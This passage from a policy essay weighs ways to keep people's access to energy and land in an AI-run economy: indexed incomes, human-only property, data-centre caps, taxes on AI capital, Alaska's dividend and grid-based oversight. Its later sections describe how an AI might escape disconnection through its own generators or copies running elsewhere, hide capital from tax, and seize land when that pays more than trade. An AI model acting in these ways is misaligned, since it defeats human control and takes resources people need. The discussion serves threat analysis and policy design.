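A subsistence income would help people whom AI-run firms had outbid for energy, but only while it kept up with the price. On the lowest estimate, a decent life takes 4,250 kilowatt-hours per person a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that costs $425, so an annual income of $600 would cover it. If the price rises tenfold, $600 buys only 600 kilowatt-hours, an average of 68 watts over the year, which is less than a human body uses.

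| What a person receives each year | Energy at $0.10 per kWh | Energy at $1 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $600, fixed | 6,000 kWh | 600 kWh |
| $600, raised in line with general prices | 6,000 kWh | 1,140 kWh |
| 4,250 kWh in kind | 4,250 kWh | 4,250 kWh |
| A share of a power station that yields 5,000 kWh | 5,000 kWh | 5,000 kWh |

In the second row, energy makes up a tenth of the price index and nothing else gets more expensive, so the index rises by only 90 percent. Indexing the income to the price of energy would work, but the treasury would have to pay $6,000 per person instead of $600.

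A person entitled to energy in kind is protected from the price rise. Someone who owns a share of the output gains from it, because she can sell the 750 kilowatt-hours she doesn't need for $750 instead of $75. But a share is riskier than a guarantee in kind if output falls. If a breakdown halves production, she receives only 2,500 kilowatt-hours, whereas a guarantor would have to make up the shortfall.

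*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) applies similar reasoning to an economy that grows enormously in virtual goods while food stays scarce. A tiny share of such an economy might buy too little food to survive on.

Iran has come close to testing a fixed income. In December 2010 the government cut energy subsidies, multiplying the price of fuel, and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. The government left the payment unchanged for years, and by 2020 inflation had erased more than four-fifths of its value.

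Since 2003, South Africa has entitled poor households to 50 free kilowatt-hours of electricity a month. Inflation can't erode this allowance because it is given in electricity rather than money. But it comes to 600 kilowatt-hours a year, the same as the inadequate income in the table, and a whole household has to share it. Many municipalities also fail to provide it to everyone who qualifies, and households can't use it during a blackout.

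### Property that only people may hold

Owning a share of a power station protects people only until they sell it. Korinek's second option, a *human reservation*, would give people restricted property rights. He doesn't specify the restrictions, but an obvious one would be to let owners sell only to other humans.

The reservation wouldn't have to be very large. If feeding one person takes 650 square metres of wheat field, eight billion people need 5.2 million square kilometres, about a third of the world's cropland and 3.5 percent of its land. Supplying everyone with 485 watts from solar panels that produce 40 watts per square metre would take roughly another 100,000 square kilometres, not counting the gaps between rows of panels.

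Keeping buyers out is harder. Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began dividing their reservations into private plots. The government sold much of the land left over to settlers, and many families later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 the tribes held only 48 million acres. An AI-run firm might not need Congress to change the law if it could have a human sign the purchase for it, or lease the land for 99 years.

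### Steering machines towards other resources

In Korinek's model, steering technological progress could aim either to have machines run on resources that people don't need or to keep production dependent on work that only people can do.

*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) proposes that governments use property rights and contracts to encourage AI to use separate resources, getting its energy and materials from deep underground or off the planet. AI could also buy uninhabitable land, and the money could pay for human welfare.

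The proposal calls underground energy inexhaustible, which is too optimistic. The Earth holds an enormous store of heat, but only about 47 terawatts of it reach the surface naturally. Any heat that machines brought up beyond that would warm the planet, as heat from a nuclear reactor does. An extra 1,700 terawatts would warm it by 1 °C. Geothermal plants turn roughly an eighth of their heat into electricity, so staying within that amount would leave AI about 200 terawatts of electricity. That is ten times the energy people use today, but a machine economy that doubled every year would soon reach the limit.

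Keeping human work essential would probably be even harder, because firms profit from removing it. A law could require a human operator in every power station, but a country that dropped the requirement would have cheaper electricity. Any effort to keep people necessary also has to start early, because once AI systems design their own machines, they can remove any need for people that human engineers left in.

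### Limits on what data centres may use

Noah Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid jobs requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. In his 2026 introduction in Noahpinion, he suggests that the law could impose this limit by restricting the land and energy that data centres use. He wants something looser than the "hard cap" he attributes to Senator Bernie Sanders, but doesn't say where the limit should be.

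Suppose a country generates 100 terawatt-hours a year and caps data centres' use at 20. Their owners can't bid for the other 80, however much they would pay. If AI becomes more valuable, the price of computing rises, but the price of heating doesn't have to. The cap directly addresses the scenario where firms outbid people, and it doesn't require anyone to work out which firms an AI controls.

Most of the limits proposed or adopted in 2026 were temporary. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres across the United States until Congress had passed safeguards. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres in April, but the governor vetoed it. Many American counties and towns have adopted pauses, often for six months or a year, and Texas paused approvals of large electricity users in August. Singapore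 has a more lasting system. It paused approvals of data centres from 2019 to 2022, and now makes companies compete for a limited amount of new capacity, at least 200 megawatts in one recent round.

These measures respond mainly to concerns about bills, water use and strained grids. A pause gives officials time to write better rules, but on its own it mostly changes when and where companies build. Even a permanent national cap on data centres would not cover the robot factories and mines of an AI economy, which might use far more energy. It would also do little to protect access to fuel that countries trade. A Bangladeshi cap, for example, would not have stopped Europeans from outbidding Bangladesh for gas in 2022.

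An international limit could close both gaps. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Thomas Larsen and others in which countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the number of robots and the amount of computing capacity. Companies would buy tradable permits before building anything, and the state would share the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". An upfront payment is harder to evade than a tax on later profits. But inspectors would have to watch the zones closely, and a capable country that refused to join could outgrow the rest.

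### Taxes on energy, land and AI

Energy and land are relatively easy to tax because utilities already meter electricity and owners can't move land to avoid a tax. But a tax on electricity also raises household bills, so a government that wanted to protect access would have to return the money. For example, a tax of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour on 100 billion kilowatt-hours raises $2 billion, or $200 each for 10 million people. Someone who uses 4,250 kilowatt-hours pays $85 in tax and gains $115 overall, paid for mostly by data centres and other large users.

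Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain that a tax on rent, by contrast, need not reduce supply, because a landowner who loses nine-tenths of her rent still has the same field and earns more by renting it out than by leaving it empty. In their model, the government should keep raising such a tax as long as the resource belongs disproportionately to people to whom a dollar matters less than it does to others. They suggest that orbital slots, radio spectrum and rare-earth deposits could become important sources of rent alongside land.

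It is difficult to tell a fixed supply from one that can grow. The amount of sunny land is fixed, but a heavy tax on a solar farm's whole income would also fall on the panels, and builders would install fewer of them. The supply of rare-earth deposits also looks fixed, but paying geologists to search can turn up more.

Taxes on energy and land might also raise too little revenue, since even a tax that took everything natural resources earn would raise less than 5 percent of income. Growiec and colleagues still see a use for such taxes because they are easy to monitor.

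Several economists have proposed taxing AI software through a *token tax* on the use of AI models. (A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes.) Growiec and colleagues expect this tax to lose its effect as income shifts from software to the hardware that runs it. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service, $60 for software and $40 for computing. A 20 percent tax on the software raises $12. If competition then cuts the software's price to $2 and the customer spends the other $98 on computing for a larger job, the tax raises 40 cents.

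That result depends on taxing the value of the software. A fixed charge per million tokens would keep raising money as use grew, although developers could respond by designing tokens that each carry more text. Software might also keep earning a large share of income if one company had no serious competitors.

Taxes on consumption work well while people spend most of the economy's income, even if none of that income comes from wages. But they raise little from AI-run firms that reinvest nearly everything in more machines, because few of those machines are sold to consumers. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the AI's capital directly.

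In one model, the capital is compared to a tree from which people take a harvest. If people value next year's consumption at 96 percent of this year's, the best tax in the simplest version of the model is 4 percent of whatever the AI has left each year after its own spending. If the capital starts at 100 and grows to 120, the tax brings in 4.8 and leaves 115.2. Taking 20 each year instead would return the capital to 100, so it would never grow. People would get more at first, but after about ten years the 4 percent tax would also bring in 20 a year, and later much more.

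Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax rate rises to about 11 percent if people are less willing to put off consumption, which they consider more realistic. People who need heating this winter, for example, can't wait ten years. Korinek and Lockwood also assume that the AI pays the tax without hiding its capital, moving it abroad or resisting. A government could therefore use their calculation to choose a rate, but the calculation gives no reason to expect that the AI would pay.

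### Owning the machines

*Universal basic capital* would give everyone a share of the capital instead of a payment from those who own it. Under one proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss, large firms would have to give part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares". Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales within the country, so moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't reduce what it owed.

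A tax on capital that financed an equal payment to everyone could give people about the same income as shared ownership of the capital. Growiec and colleagues speculate that the tax would be easier to undermine. A small group would still own the machines, and its members would gain by hiding profits and lobbying for payments that grew more slowly than the economy. Under shared ownership, people's income would rise automatically as the capital grew.

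Shared ownership of energy would last only if people couldn't sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them for a few dollars, and much of Russian industry soon belonged to a small number of buyers. When the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's native peoples in 1971, it created companies for them and transferred 44 million acres. People may not sell their shares in these companies unless the shareholders vote to allow it.

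The comparison by Growiec and colleagues is about inequality, not access. A policy could halve the gap between rich and poor and still leave the poor without enough heating, or it could keep everyone warm while the gap grew. The assets a public fund holds also matter. If it held only AI companies and the owners of energy later gained the leverage, its dividend might buy less energy every year. A fund that also owned power stations and land would be closer to the arrangement in the last row of the table.

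### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska has run a fund of this kind since 1976. Shortly before oil began to flow from the North Slope, voters amended the constitution to require the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties. The fund invests the money around the world and is now worth more than $80 billion, over $100,000 for each resident. Since 1982 the state has paid an annual dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full year, including children.

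Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but not the dividend. Until 2016, a formula based on the fund's earnings set the amount. That year, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. A 2018 law lets the state use about 5 percent of the fund's value each year, and most of that now pays for public services.

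| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The old dividend formula is still law and would have paid more than $3,500 in 2025. Alaska instead paid $1,000, which after inflation was worth less than a third of the first dividend. The state has no income tax or general sales tax, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money in every budget and is often cut.

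Even so, no legislature has abolished it. A benefit that almost every voter receives has many defenders, which is a good reason to create one before people need it. But those defenders protect it through elections, so a government that no longer feared voters could end the dividend simply by not funding it in the budget.

Alaska also protects some access to energy directly. In remote villages, where electricity often comes from diesel generators, the state pays part of a household's bill for the first 750 kilowatt-hours each month. The state therefore bears most of any rise in the cost of diesel. In 2021 the governor's administration claimed that a budget rule allowed it to empty the endowment that funds this programme, but a court disagreed and the villages kept the money.

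### Electricity supply as a means of oversight

These arrangements give people a claim on energy. Governments could also use the electricity supply to control AI itself, which matters more if the danger is a misaligned system or a small group plotting a coup. A large data centre is hard to hide, its operator has to apply for a connection, and it needs electricity for as long as it runs.

The mildest arrangement is to require customers to disclose what they will use electricity for when they connect to the grid. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate category for customers who use at least 50 kilowatts to mine cryptocurrency. A customer who declared another purpose but is found to be mining within five years faces different connection costs. European Union rules require data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use each year, but not what their computers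 are doing. A rule for advanced AI might require data centres to disclose who rents their computers and whether the computers are used to train the most capable models. Inspectors would have to check the answers, because electricity meter readings don't show whether computers are training a model or streaming video.

A government could also attach conditions to the electricity supply. It might offer faster connection, or priority during shortages, to a data centre that accepted safety audits and proved that its shutdown procedure worked. Hydro-Québec can already order cryptocurrency miners to cut demand to 5 percent of their recent peak, at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Grid operators know little about AI, but they wouldn't have to judge its safety themselves. Utilities often wait for an electrical inspector's approval before they connect a new building, and they could also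 wait for an AI safety authority's approval before they connect a data centre.

The crudest measure is to disconnect a site from the grid. The machines there would stop once their backup fuel ran out, often after a day or two, but a copy of the model could keep running elsewhere. Disconnection might also cut off hospital records or banking systems hosted in the same building. If AI ran the grid, the order to disconnect might have to pass through it, so operators would need switches they could work by hand. Attackers have already targeted shutdown systems. In 2017 engineers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia discovered malicious software in the system meant to shut the plant down safely.

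These arrangements weaken when AI companies generate their own electricity. If a site needs 500 megawatts and has turbines for 400, cutting it off from the grid removes only a fifth of its supply. The government would have to extend its rules to private generators, gas pipelines and permits, but a site with its own reactor might hold enough fuel for more than a year. A company can also build data centers abroad and serve the same customers through data cables. Strict conditions in one country could lead companies to move sooner, unless the other countries with enough electricity and chips imposed similar conditions.

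Governments therefore have more of this leverage now, while companies are short of electricity and waiting to connect to the grid, than they may have in ten years. They could also abuse it. A government office that knows who uses the best AI and can switch off a data centre could spy on the opposition or shut down a critic's business, so its orders would need time limits and court review.

### Who could enforce the rules?

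A common objection is that each of these arrangements needs an enforcer stronger than the parties it binds. In the "jungle" that Gans describes, there is no enforcer, and people keep only what the strongest AI doesn't want. A law that reserved farmland for humans would not stop a system that could defeat the police from taking the land.

The objection is weaker while people still hold political power. A large bank is stronger than any tax inspector, but it pays its taxes because courts, police and other banks would act together against a bank that refused. AI companies still depend on permits, staff, customers and foreign chip factories, so governments can enforce rules on them, though often slowly and amid a lot of lobbying.

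*AI rights for human safety* argues that people's claims might survive without a stronger enforcer if AI systems had something to lose. It says that, by default, people and AI would face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. Letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue would allow small, profitable trades that give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

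Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year from trading with people and values each year's gain 5 percent less than the one before. All its future trade is then worth about 20 units. If seizing everything would bring it a net 15 units, it does better by continuing to trade. If better machines cut the value of human work to half a unit a year, future trade is worth about 10 units and the AI does better by seizing. Trade therefore protects people less as their work loses value, even though they would then need more protection.

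Giving AI systems property rights also conflicts with Korinek's second option. A reader of *AI rights for human safety* asked whether capable AI systems with such rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods, which raises again the question of what their wages would buy. With property rights, AI systems might be less likely to seize resources but more likely to outbid people for them. A compromise would let AI systems own companies and machines but cap their wealth and keep them from buying the land and energy that people need to live.

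A further danger arises if a small group controls both the AI and the state. If everyone's payments go through one office, whoever runs it can withhold them from an opponent's district. Energy supplied directly is more vulnerable to this than money, because an official can stop it within seconds. Spreading ownership and generation among many people and towns would protect people better in this case, even if a single national system would be cheaper.

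| Arrangement | Who has to keep it working | What people would have if they lost political power |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence income, tax or public dividend | A treasury | Savings from past payments |
| Energy in kind | A utility and its engineers | Whatever the new rulers chose to supply |
| Land reserved for humans | Courts and police | The land, until someone stronger wanted it |
| Cap on data centres | Inspectors | The energy that AI had no use for |
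| Shares in AI companies | Managers who report honestly | Dividends, if the new rulers still respected contracts |
| Disconnection | Staff who can reach the switch | Little, once data centres had their own supply |
| Household panels and batteries | The household and makers of spare parts | Some electricity for perhaps ten years or more |

Household equipment can supply energy for the longest time without anyone's permission. Solar panels often work for 25 years or more, although their batteries and electronics usually need replacing sooner. An AI that would seize a village's dam to gain 45 megawatts might leave rooftop panels alone, because collecting them a few hundred watts at a time would take more effort than they were worth, but it might still take the land under the houses.
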